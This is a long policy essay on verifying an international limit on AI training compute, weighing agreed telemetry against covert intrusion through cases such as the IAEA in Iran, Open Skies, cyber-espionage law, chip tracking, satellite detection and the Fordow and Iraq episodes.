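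Staff in Vienna see missing data on wall-mounted screens and contact the station to find out why. Some gaps are caused by power cuts or by rodents chewing through cables. Each link is meant to be available 99.5 to 99.95 per cent of the time. At the lower figure, a link could be down for about 44 hours a year, long enough for the example hall to perform a sixteenth of a forbidden run. That seems tolerable for one hall, but a treaty should also require the gaps to be added up across all halls, because 40 halls working together during those hours could complete two forbidden runs.

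The network is a good model for signing data and noticing gaps, but a weaker one for sharing data. Seismometers record ground motion, which reveals few secrets, and several stations usually record the same explosion, so a false reading would stand out. Only instruments inside a data centre can measure its workload closely, and their readings are commercially valuable.

### The recordings Iran kept

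The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had cameras in Iran to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Iran and the agency agreed that the equipment would keep running and the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months but could not see the recordings. Iran promised to hand them over if the parties restored the deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) describes the withholding of the recordings as a pressure tactic.

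In June 2021 an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When Iran let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) see the agency's four cameras that September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, according to an IAEA report seen by Bloomberg (2021). Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, doubted the footage had just disappeared. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the agency could not be certain whether the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

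On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency that it would remove all 27 cameras installed for the deal, along with instruments that measured uranium enrichment and the flow of heavy water. The Arms Control Association describes the step as retaliation for a resolution by the agency's board. Around 40 cameras covered by Iran's separate, permanent safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

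The agency used the term "continuity of knowledge" for its ability to account for a country's activities without a break. After Karaj, it could no longer fully recover that continuity for centrifuge parts, but it still expected to check Iran's declarations against the surviving recordings. The removals threatened that check too, though Grossi estimated that the agency might still manage if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. By September he was saying that, even if Iran returned to the deal, the agency would have to establish whether the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate. The Jewish Press (2022) quotes his warning that "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's stock of centrifuges and heavy water.

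Better cryptography would have helped only a little. If the cameras had sent a hash of each recording to Vienna, the agency could later have proved that nobody had edited the files, but it still could not have watched them. An AI treaty should therefore require that coarse readings be sent abroad as soon as the instruments take them, and that a second copy of the remaining data be kept in another building in case of an accident or an attack.

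### Three possible custodians

If only the observing state receives the readings, few people have copies, and its analysts can recheck old data whenever they develop a better method. But the observing state is also the rival the host fears most. The host would keep an identical copy, so it would at least know what the rival had.

Sharing data with all parties lets smaller states judge for themselves, but each additional recipient is another place from which it can leak. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, any member could ask for copies of the pictures. It had to specify the sensor and the period and notify the country in the pictures, so each country could track who had pictures of its territory. An AI treaty should include the same duty to notify.

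Recipients' use of the data is harder to control. Article IX(4) lets members use it only for the treaty's purposes, but these are broad, and the preamble mentions arms control, crisis management and possibly environmental protection. The article contradicts Jones's claim that members may use the data for any purpose, but his claim is closer to the truth in practice, because a host can't see what foreign analysts do with their copies.

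The members tried to tighten the rule. Graef reports in *The Skies are Closing In* that a decision by the treaty's commission classified the data as "sensitive information" and required members to keep them secure. Neither the treaty nor the decision expressly prohibited passing data to a non-member. The omission mattered when the United States left the treaty in November 2020 and its allies stayed in.

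According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, demanded a written commitment on 12 November 2020 that data from flights over Russia would not reach the United States, and in December Russia proposed an amendment to the commission's decision. The other members agreed to talks continuing in late January, but a Russian note of 22 December gave them until 1 January 2021 to accept its demands in legally binding form. Sixteen European states refused but offered to keep talking. On 27 January, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov defended the decision to leave by citing the missing guarantees, according to Interfax's *Question of Russia's withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty resolved*.

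The allies considered the demand unnecessary because the treaty already restricted use. Graef thinks the Russian concern had some basis, and notes that no technical measure can fully stop data from spreading. Whether or not Russia was looking for a pretext, an AI treaty could easily avoid this quarrel by specifying who may receive the readings, whether that includes allies and companies, and what happens to old copies when a member leaves.

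An international body could keep the readings from the observing state and release only its conclusions. This would suit a host worried about trade secrets, but the observing state would have to trust the body's staff and methods. The United States and China would also first have to create the body or find one they both accept. If the host withheld the data, the body could do no more about it than the IAEA can.

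The best arrangement probably uses different custodians for different data. Power readings and traffic totals could go straight to the observing state. More detailed readings could stay on site, while both governments and a neutral third party hold their hashes so that nobody could later dispute the readings. Traffic content would never leave the isolated room.

No arrangement for data that stays on site can fully satisfy both sides. If the host must consent before the archive is opened, it can refuse, as Iran did, but without that power it can't protect its secrets. The treaty therefore needs a deadline after which a refusal counts as a violation. Grossi's estimate of three to four weeks for Iran would be too long for AI, because the example hall would cross the training threshold on the 29th day.

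## What consent changes in law and in the use of evidence

A deadline for opening the stored readings would bind the host only because the host had consented when it joined the treaty. Consent also determines what the observing state may lawfully do inside the building and how it can use the readings afterwards.

### Permission and its limits

The basic rule is Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*. If one state validly consents to another's act, the act does not wrong the consenting state as long as it "remains within the limits of that consent". The commission is a UN body of lawyers, and courts often treat its articles as a statement of existing law even though they are not a treaty.

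If a foreign intelligence service secretly installed a network tap in a data hall, the host state would have a strong legal complaint. If the host has agreed to the tap, the same device can lawfully copy the same traffic. Article 20 matters mainly for equipment that the observing state controls. It isn't needed when the host takes the readings itself and sends them abroad, because the observing state then does nothing on the host's territory.

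Suppose the treaty allows the observing state to record hourly traffic totals, but its tap also records which servers exchange the data. The extra recording falls outside the host's consent and breaches the treaty, so the host can object without having to show that espionage in general is illegal.

Article 20 applies only between the two states concerned. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, China can't consent on Malaysia's behalf to American instruments there, so a treaty between the United States and China could cover the site only if Malaysia agreed.

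Tolerating an intrusion is different from consenting to it. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state must express its consent, so other states can't presume it. A lawyer might argue that years of muted reactions amount to acquiescence, but even then the state could lose only its right to pursue old claims, and it would not have permitted future intrusions.

### Whether spying needs permission at all

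Consent changes the legal status of remote access only if the access would otherwise be unlawful, and governments disagree about whether remote espionage is unlawful. The African Union (2024), which represents 55 states, declared that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, even if it does no harm. The Chinese government's *China’s Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* also rules out access "without permission" and specifically condemns espionage by computer.

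Canada takes the opposite view. Its *International Law applicable in cyberspace* (2022) argues that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty, although national laws may prohibit it. Canada looks for significant harmful effects, and it thinks that even an operation that forces the victim to reinstall an operating system is probably not harmful enough to be a breach.

According to Just Security, Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that international law had no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty through its networks. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) kept that position. On this view, a cyber operation that falls short of force is unlawful if it breaks the rule against intervention, which bars one state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself.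 Secretly copying a job log would hardly count as coercion.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, concludes that peacetime espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that the method may be. Most of its experts also thought that calling an operation espionage does not make it legal, as CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains. The Cipher Brief quotes them as saying they "were incapable of achieving consensus" on remote espionage with especially severe consequences.

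Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that all such intrusions are unlawful. A state has the exclusive right to exercise government powers on its territory. An intruder who manipulates a server there exercises one of those powers, because the state's own police would often need a court order to obtain the same data. The rule has never required damage. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, American officials called it a clear violation of sovereignty without claiming that it had damaged anything.

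The disagreement is about where a remote intrusion takes place. The balloon was in American airspace, whereas a hacker may never leave his own country, and Canada does not count the effects of his work abroad as physical presence. Terry replies that the hacker still changes and copies something on a machine inside the target state. That description seems right, but it doesn't show that governments have accepted the legal conclusion.

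Terry argues persuasively that states have not agreed on a special exception for espionage, but his claim that the law against it is already settled is less persuasive because several governments openly reject his reading. China's declared position also fits badly with the large-scale espionage that he and many others attribute to it. The uncertainty may last, partly because customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, and outsiders rarely see what states do in cyberspace. The general counsel of the US Department of Defense made this point in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* (2023).

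The uncertainty could lead to disputes over countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state injured by an unlawful act may take to make the offender comply. Suppose American intelligence copied the logs of a Chinese training cluster without damaging it. China could call the copying unlawful and claim a right to countermeasures. If the United States took Canada's view, it would regard those countermeasures as unlawful. Both governments could accept that a session under a treaty was lawful without settling that disagreement. Canada and Britain say that different theories need not stop states from agreeing on particular cases.

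### Police requests and invited teams

States already allow some cross-border access to data by consent. Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, lets investigators in one member country obtain stored data from another if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees voluntarily. For example, a witness in France could open an email account for the French police when the messages were stored in another member country, and the police would not have to ask that country's government.

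Russia was a member of the Council of Europe until 2022 but never joined the convention. Terry reports that both Russia and China objected that Article 32(b) violates sovereignty by allowing access to data without the consent of the state where they are stored. He infers that both also regard cyber espionage as unlawful. This is fairly indirect evidence of Russia's position, since a government can object to foreign police accessing its data and still reserve the right to spy.

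If an American company agreed to let Chinese officials read its chip counters, Washington would probably object much as Moscow did to Article 32(b). Granted access removes that objection because the host government consents first. Article 32(b) is also a poor model for routine monitoring because it concerns particular data that somebody chooses to disclose, often for a criminal case.

"Hunt forward" missions involve much closer access. Since 2018, US Cyber Command, the military organisation for cyber operations, has sent teams to partner countries at their invitation to search agreed networks for foreign intruders. In 2022, a team completed a three-month mission in Lithuania, working with local specialists on defence and foreign-ministry networks. The host gets help finding intruders, and the Americans see hostile software before it reaches their own networks. Cyber Command has sometimes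 published samples of the software it found.

These missions show that a government will admit foreign military specialists to sensitive networks when it expects to benefit and can decide where they work. But Lithuania and the United States are allies looking for a third country's hackers, while visitors under an AI treaty would be checking whether their host was cheating. A hunt forward host can also end the visit whenever it likes, whereas a treaty would oblige a state to accept sessions even when it would prefer not to.

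### Whose consent counts when a company owns the hall

In international law, the host state gives the consent that matters. Under its domestic law, though, the state may still need the company's agreement or a legal power to override a refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent because international inspectors have to enter private chemical plants to verify compliance.

The convention protects trade secrets through a procedure called managed access. When another member demands an inspection of a suspicious site, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled substances. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a program that reports whether a cluster is training a model but doesn't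 reveal the model's size.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 put the United States' treaty obligations into domestic law. The government first asks a facility's owner or operator to consent to an inspection, which they may refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful. In certain cases, companies can also seek compensation from the US government for losses inspectors cause, including by taking confidential business information.

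An AI law could follow the same steps, although a warrant for one visit would not easily cover meters that run all year. Congress might prefer to make consent a condition of a licence to operate a very large data centre, so that the company would know about the meters before building. The compensation rule would be especially valuable because an AI developer could lose far more from a leaked training method than from a few days of disruption.

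Two other provisions of the American act would be dangerous to copy. The first lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. With the same power under an AI law, he could cancel the sessions most likely to reveal a secret military training run. The second bars chemical samples taken in the United States from going to a foreign laboratory. If an AI law treated telemetry the same way, readings could not leave the country, and the observing state would have to analyze them on site. China would presumably claim the same exceptions.

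A cloud provider can consent to a power meter on its own electricity supply, but the job records may belong to a customer who rents the chips. In their guidance, the Budapest Convention's members similarly consider service providers unlikely to be able to give valid consent to the disclosure of their users' data, because providers usually only hold the data for somebody else. A host government should therefore require data-centre owners to include consent to the treaty's readings in their rental contracts. Otherwise, a customer could block a session that both governments and the owner had accepted.

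### Evidence that others can see

If a government discovers a forbidden training run by hacking and publishes the stolen logs, the host can look for how it got in and close off that access. If the government publishes only its conclusion, other governments have to take its word. The UK government maintains that a state has no general legal duty to disclose the information behind an accusation about a cyber operation. Withholding that information protects the accuser's sources but doesn't make the accusation more convincing.

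Jones describes the same difficulty in his account of the Treaty on Open Skies. The United States may know that something is happening but be unable to prove it without compromising intelligence sources and methods. Treaty members could share Open Skies pictures much more easily, because the host country knew about the flight and nobody had to explain where the pictures came from. He quotes Joe Biden saying in 2020 that the Obama administration had used the flights to disprove Russian disinformation about Ukraine.

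Readings from a treaty session would have the same advantage. The observing state could show them to an ally, or to a parliament that doubted whether the treaty was working, without revealing anything new to the host about foreign spying. The host would also find it hard to call the readings forgeries, because it would have its own signed copies.

The observing state still needs the host's permission to share the evidence with others. Even under Open Skies, a state could not publish whatever it liked, and an AI host would want tighter rules. A workable compromise would let the observing state publish coarse figures, such as hourly traffic totals from the disputed days, if the host failed to explain them within a fixed period. Without such a rule, the observing state could obtain evidence lawfully and still be unable to use it publicly.

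Small states would gain the most from wider sharing. The African Union warned that rules allowing some intrusions would favour the most powerful states, which have the skills to carry them out. A country without a capable hacking service can't judge for itself whether the United States and China are respecting a limit on AI training. If the treaty gave it copies of the readings, it could at least check their claims. Jones considers this one of the main benefits of Open Skies for its smaller members. A treaty between two great powers would not automatically include such sharing, since they might prefer to keep the data to themselves.

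### A visitor with a known purpose

Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that governments can mistake defensive intrusions for preparations to attack. States have a defensive reason to enter each other's networks, which is to learn what a rival is planning. But an attacker also has to enter early, to study the network and prepare tools that work on it. A government that discovers a foreign intruder can't reliably tell the two apart, and may assume the worst. If it responds with intrusions of its own, its rival faces the same uncertainty.

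The US Department of Defense shares part of this concern. In the 2023 speech, its general counsel warned that cyber operations could cause unintended escalation when rivals lack the shared experience and norms to interpret each other's intentions.

The suspicion would be reasonable for AI facilities. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), Corn and Jensen, two American legal scholars, examined the legality of sabotaging China's AI development, for example by corrupting the data on which Chinese developers train their models. They concluded that a carefully designed operation might not break international law, though some operations could amount to unlawful intervention. They did not recommend sabotage, but a Chinese engineer who found American software on a training cluster could not assume that American lawyers would have ruled it out.

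An authorised session avoids much of this uncertainty, because the host knows the visitor's purpose. The host would still have to inspect the instruments, since someone could hide an attack tool in an authorised device.

Granted access makes only the authorised readings less alarming. Unexplained software elsewhere in the data centre would be as alarming as before, and perhaps more so. If the observing state already had a legal way to check whether the cluster was training, it could hardly claim that it had broken in only to find that out.

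### Agreed readings and disputed conclusions

A critic could object to these arguments that legality doesn't produce trust. The American government treated Russia's Open Skies flights as a threat even though they were lawful. A state that expects its rival to cheat may see permitted access as a chance for the rival to gather intelligence more easily.

Agreement on a measurement does not settle what it means. Suppose traffic between servers in a declared hall rises a thousandfold for two days. The observing state says the host has started training a model. The host says it was moving stored data and running a weather simulation. Both governments accept the traffic totals but can still disagree about whether anyone broke the treaty.

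A government that consents to inspections can still reject their findings. North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in the early 1990s, and their analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea disputed the finding and refused access to two sites that might have settled the question. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

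Consent still allowed the agency to explain its findings to other governments and ask for access to particular places, which would have been much harder for an intelligence service with a stolen document. An AI treaty could shorten such disputes by specifying what the host must produce after a suspicious reading. For the hall with the unusual traffic, that might be the declared weather program and a chance to rerun part of it in the isolated room. If the rerun produced a similar traffic pattern, the host would have a credible explanation. If the host refused, the observing state would still not have proved that the host had trained a forbidden model, but it could show other governments a clear breach of the duty to explain.

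## What granted access would miss

An observing state could have perfect data from 40 declared halls and still not know about a forty-first that the host left off the list. The host's duty to explain suspicious readings wouldn't help there, because nobody would be taking readings. Some forbidden work doesn't even need a hall. How much granted access would miss, and whether intrusion would do any better, depends on the kind of violation.

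| Violation | What granted access could show | What intrusion could show | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centre | Nothing | Plans, purchases and messages of the people who build and run it | Satellite images, chip records, whistleblowers |
| Forbidden run at a declared site | Most undisguised runs and some disguised ones | Code, job logs and what the engineers say about them | Interviews with staff |
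| Run split over many small sites | Unusual traffic, at those sites that the host has declared | The same as above, from any one site or from the team that coordinates them | Chip records, internet traffic between sites, whistleblowers |
| Forbidden research that uses little compute | Almost nothing until somebody uses the results in a large run | Notes, code and messages | Whistleblowers, interviews, the movements of well-known researchers |

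Intrusion looks better in every row, but only if the intruder gets into the right network and stays there unnoticed.

### A data centre that is not on the list

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared clusters from searching for undeclared ones. A verifier must first confirm that declared work is what the host claims, and that the known data centres have no unexplained computing time. It must then establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips large enough for a violation. Telemetry does not help with this second task, however many sessions the treaty allows.

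Adam Segal asked Code and Dagger how a state with access to one server would know there were no others. Iraq had already shown how serious this problem is. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings of the same complex. Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of that programme.

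Segal's question has no good answer for hacking tools, since anyone can copy a program onto another machine. But AI chips are physical goods from a handful of factories, so an observer can start with the number produced and subtract the ones it can find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, did a rough version of this with figures from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

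A million chips as fast as those in the example hall could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days, though nobody is likely to have gathered that many in one place. With 100,000 missing chips, a cheat would need 29 days, and with 10,000 it would need more than nine months. To keep the number missing down to 10,000, the observer would have to account for 99.95 per cent of the world's stock. The observer could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had located buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

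Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants can make advanced AI chips, whereas about 500 data centres draw more than ten megawatts, and most of the industry's electricity goes to non-AI work. Tracking from the factory works well for chips not yet made but much less well for those already sold, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's chip imports with the needs of its declared facilities. That might expose a large diversion, but chips a country makes for itself would not appear in customs data.

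### What satellite images can and can't settle

Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a site in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, which is about as fast as a chip in the example hall. They expect satellites to find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (ten megawatts) or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that would look strange on an ordinary building with the same floor area. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 chips fits into a shipping container.

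The ten-megawatt limit comes from a single public test, in which Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. But in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic.

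These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Clymer's result concerns data centres in the images his program received, while a program searching a whole country also has to reject every warehouse and factory. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Electricity records might shorten the list, but cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand for power as data centres. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

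Satellite images are far more useful once an analyst knows the location. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site suggested a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts, which fits the published figure of 300 but is too wide a range for enforcing a cap. Images taken during construction may even show where the rows of racks will stand, but once the roof is on, they show little more than whether cars are parked outside.

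Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, so rivals have some time to notice a secret one being built from scratch. They have less time if a state puts chips into an existing building. If the host actively conceals the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than open research suggests.

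The gap is also a problem for honest governments. Barnett notes that states may keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone count them. The other side then can't distinguish an air force processing its own satellite pictures from one training a forbidden model.

### Why surprise matters at a declared site

Telemetry works best against a forbidden training run in a declared hall, where the instruments are installed. But the host has the advantage of knowing from the list of halls where the observing state can't look, from the schedule when nobody is looking, and from the list of sensors which features of a run it would have to disguise.

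Stored readings solve most of the scheduling problem. There is no equally good remedy for disguise, because the host can see from the agreed measurement list everything it needs to worry about. In the tests with chip counters, Rahman and Tajdari's program detected fewer than half of the hardest unfamiliar disguises.

An intruder who reaches the host's network can read a job's code, or a message in which one engineer tells another to keep the job out of the declared records, rather than infer the job's purpose from its electricity use. No instrument on the list could supply such evidence. The host also can't remove evidence ahead of an intrusion it doesn't expect, although any government running a forbidden programme will assume that somebody is trying to get in. It may keep damaging facts out of writing, or plant false records for the intruder to find. The observing state would then have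 no signed copy to check the stolen material against.

### One run, twenty sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each centre would draw about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and so be too small for satellites to detect reliably. They suppose that splitting the work might add 30 per cent to the cost, which a government set on cheating could easily afford. If the added cost were all extra computing, the forbidden run in the example would take 38 days instead of 29.

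*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training worked with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which weakens the common objection that training requires too much communication between chips. The paper warns that forbidden runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if this progress continues.

Granted access would still have some value if the host had declared the small sites. In the DeepSeek estimate, each copy of the model exchanged more than 100 billion bytes a second during training. If that traffic were cut a hundredfold, it would still be about a billion bytes a second, ten times what a site with 5,000 chips would send out if it served text to customers, so the hourly traffic totals would still look wrong. After another hundredfold cut, the training traffic would be a tenth of the customer traffic and easy to overlook.

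For undeclared sites, Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but he expects that a competent adversary might evade them.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to spot in photographs, but probably also makes it easier for an intruder or informant to expose. Twenty sites need twenty sets of technicians, and an intruder or a recruiter of informants has to succeed at only one site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a plan for verifying it, lists the people involved in such a project, from AI researchers and hardware vendors to the technicians who maintain the air conditioning. Few of them need to know what the chips are for, but a technician could usefully report just that an unmarked building is full of AI chips.

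### Research on eight chips

Some of the most important forbidden work might never come near a compute threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these improvements with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, which is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in the example. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In a declared hall, such an experiment would occupy eight of 100,000 chips, and readings combined across large groups of chips would hide it.

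Research of this kind makes the other violations easier. Barnett reports estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at a factor of three, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could, after two years, do about as much in a month as the example hall does today. The treaty's threshold would also be far too high by then.

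As a partial remedy, Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody has published or declared. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a lot of compute to find out which ones work. Under this review, a cheat could still do the research in secret but couldn't use it in any of the large halls without risking detection. The review could run automatically in the isolated room, so the rival wouldn't see the code. It would still require much more access than power readings and traffic totals, and it would fail if the host also trained the model at a hidden site.

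Before the large training run, the evidence is mostly what people know. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people can do this research, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anybody noticing. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and suggests large rewards and asylum for informants' families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe one case in which three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

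The comparison with financial fraud seems to overstate how readily insiders would report a secret AI project. Reporting an employer can end a banker's career, but an engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret military cluster risks a trial for espionage. *An International Agreement* assumes that states would sign such a treaty only if people were widely worried about AI, and that some of the worried would come forward. That may be true of the population as a whole, but a government can choose the staff of a secret project for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues are appropriately cautious, saying that the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

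Both arguments about people weaken as AI systems take over the research. A government could then run copies of a model instead of employing a team of researchers who might defect or stop publishing under their own names. The copies would still need chips, so the search would again be for hidden clusters, though smaller ones.

### Fordow and Iraq

Covert collection can find sites that granted access would miss, as the exposure of Iran's Fordow plant suggests. On 25 September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran had told the IAEA about the site only four days earlier. American officials said they had followed the project for years and believed that Iran had come forward because it had learned that they knew. IAEA inspectors were already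 visiting Iran's declared enrichment plant at Natanz, but nothing they measured there could have led them to Fordow.

This was a success against the first violation in the table, and it came before the plant had enriched any uranium. The three governments did not publish how they found the plant, so outsiders can't say how much hacking contributed and how much informants or satellites did. The agencies also had years to find Fordow while Iran built it, but a state that already had 100,000 chips in a hidden building could finish a forbidden run in a month.

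Iraq is the opposite case. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments. They had believed Iraq had mobile biological laboratories largely because of one Iraqi defector, whose claims reached them through German intelligence.

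UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Iraq had no such programme, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

Besides missing hidden sites, intelligence agencies can report ones that don't exist, as they did in Iraq. This mistake would be easy to make under an AI treaty, because a ten-megawatt cryptocurrency mine and a secret ten-megawatt AI cluster look alike to anyone who can't go inside. A government accused on the basis of secret intelligence can clear itself only by letting someone in. Fordow was handled better, because inspectors were inside the site within about a month of the agencies finding it.

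Two cases can't establish how often covert collection succeeds. The record leaves out the hidden sites that nobody found and most of the false leads that analysts dropped in time.

### Breaking into an AI developer in 2026

Fordow and Iraq provide little evidence of what hacking alone would yield at a modern AI facility. Verification researchers generally assume that a capable state can get in. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced government. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states could take many years.

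*An International Agreement* also expresses doubt that the security of current AI chips would withstand an attack by a state. AI systems can now help attackers by finding weaknesses in software and writing programs that exploit them. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the leading AI developers test advanced models for these abilities.

A state that monitors a data centre by hacking it has to stay inside for months, whereas an attacker stealing a file needs to succeed only once. A test in which an AI model breaks into a practice network therefore doesn't show that the model could remain unnoticed in a hardened AI cluster whose owner expects a foreign government to try to break in.

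Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for weaknesses and watch their networks for intruders. AI developers have an advantage because they can use their strongest models before anyone else. A Chinese agency that attacked OpenAI would therefore probably face a defender with better tools than its own, while an American agency might have better tools than a Chinese developer it attacked. If so, relying on intrusion to verify a treaty would give the American government much more assurance than the Chinese government.

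Intrusion is also likely to work worst against forbidden clusters, where the observing state needs it most. An honest company has thousands of employees who need convenient access to its clusters, and each is a possible way in. A government with one forbidden cluster can cut it off from outside networks and assign its best defenders to it. The intruder must also know that the cluster exists, or come across someone who does. Finding no trace of a forbidden run in a rival's commercial network is therefore only weak evidence that the rival isn't conducting one.

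### What better terms could recover

Negotiators could restore some of the surprise that granted access lacks without adding sensors. After each session, the observing state could choose at random which permitted readings to open from records the host had already committed to. A host that wanted to hide a training run would then have to disguise it from every instrument at once. In the simulations of site power, the most effective way to disguise even one signal made training much more expensive.

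A right to visit undeclared sites would deal with both a suspected secret facility like Fordow and another false alarm like Iraq. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since its members can demand short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how the right would work between great powers. An AI treaty could also forbid deliberate concealment from satellites, as the American–Soviet missile agreements did from 1972. The observing state could then complain about a disguised cooling plant without first proving what the plant cooled.

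Lowering the size at which a site must be declared would help catch runs split across smaller sites. *An International Agreement* proposes monitoring clusters above just 16 H100s. But a lower threshold could add thousands of sites to check. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt, and most of the small ones probably have no AI chips. Shared chip records would let the parties skip many of these if the records were nearly complete.

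Other losses would remain under any terms a government might plausibly accept. Meters could not detect eight chips in an office or show what a government intends to do next year, and military sites would probably stay closed to anything beyond a chip count. A forbidden training run that everyone missed would also be very hard to undo. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Such a model may take 10,000 chips or more to train but only a few to run. If the host later confessed and deleted the model, no remote session could show that it had deleted every copy.

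## Whether states would stop intruding

A government with the right to read its rival's meters would still want to spy, because granted access would miss hidden sites, small experiments and future plans. Its spies could also check whether the host had falsified the readings, and they would still be in place if the host ended the sessions. A US official gave this last reason to Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, to explain why the United States spied on Iraq in the 1990s without telling the UN inspectors it supported. The inspectors' organisation, the official said, "might or might not continue to operate as it was operating".

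The host couldn't easily confirm that the spying had stopped. Suppose a host is 90 per cent sure that its rival has an intruder in its networks, and its defenders have a one in five chance of finding such an intruder in any year. After a year in which they find nobody, the host should still be 88 per cent sure, and after five such years, 75 per cent sure. A state that stopped would therefore get little credit for it, which is another reason to keep spying.

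NATO didn't expect the original Open Skies plan to end spying. Its 1989 paper on the plan called the flights "a complement" to national technical means and to the checks in other arms control agreements. NATO wanted to keep eavesdropping equipment off the aircraft, but states could keep using satellites and listening posts as before.

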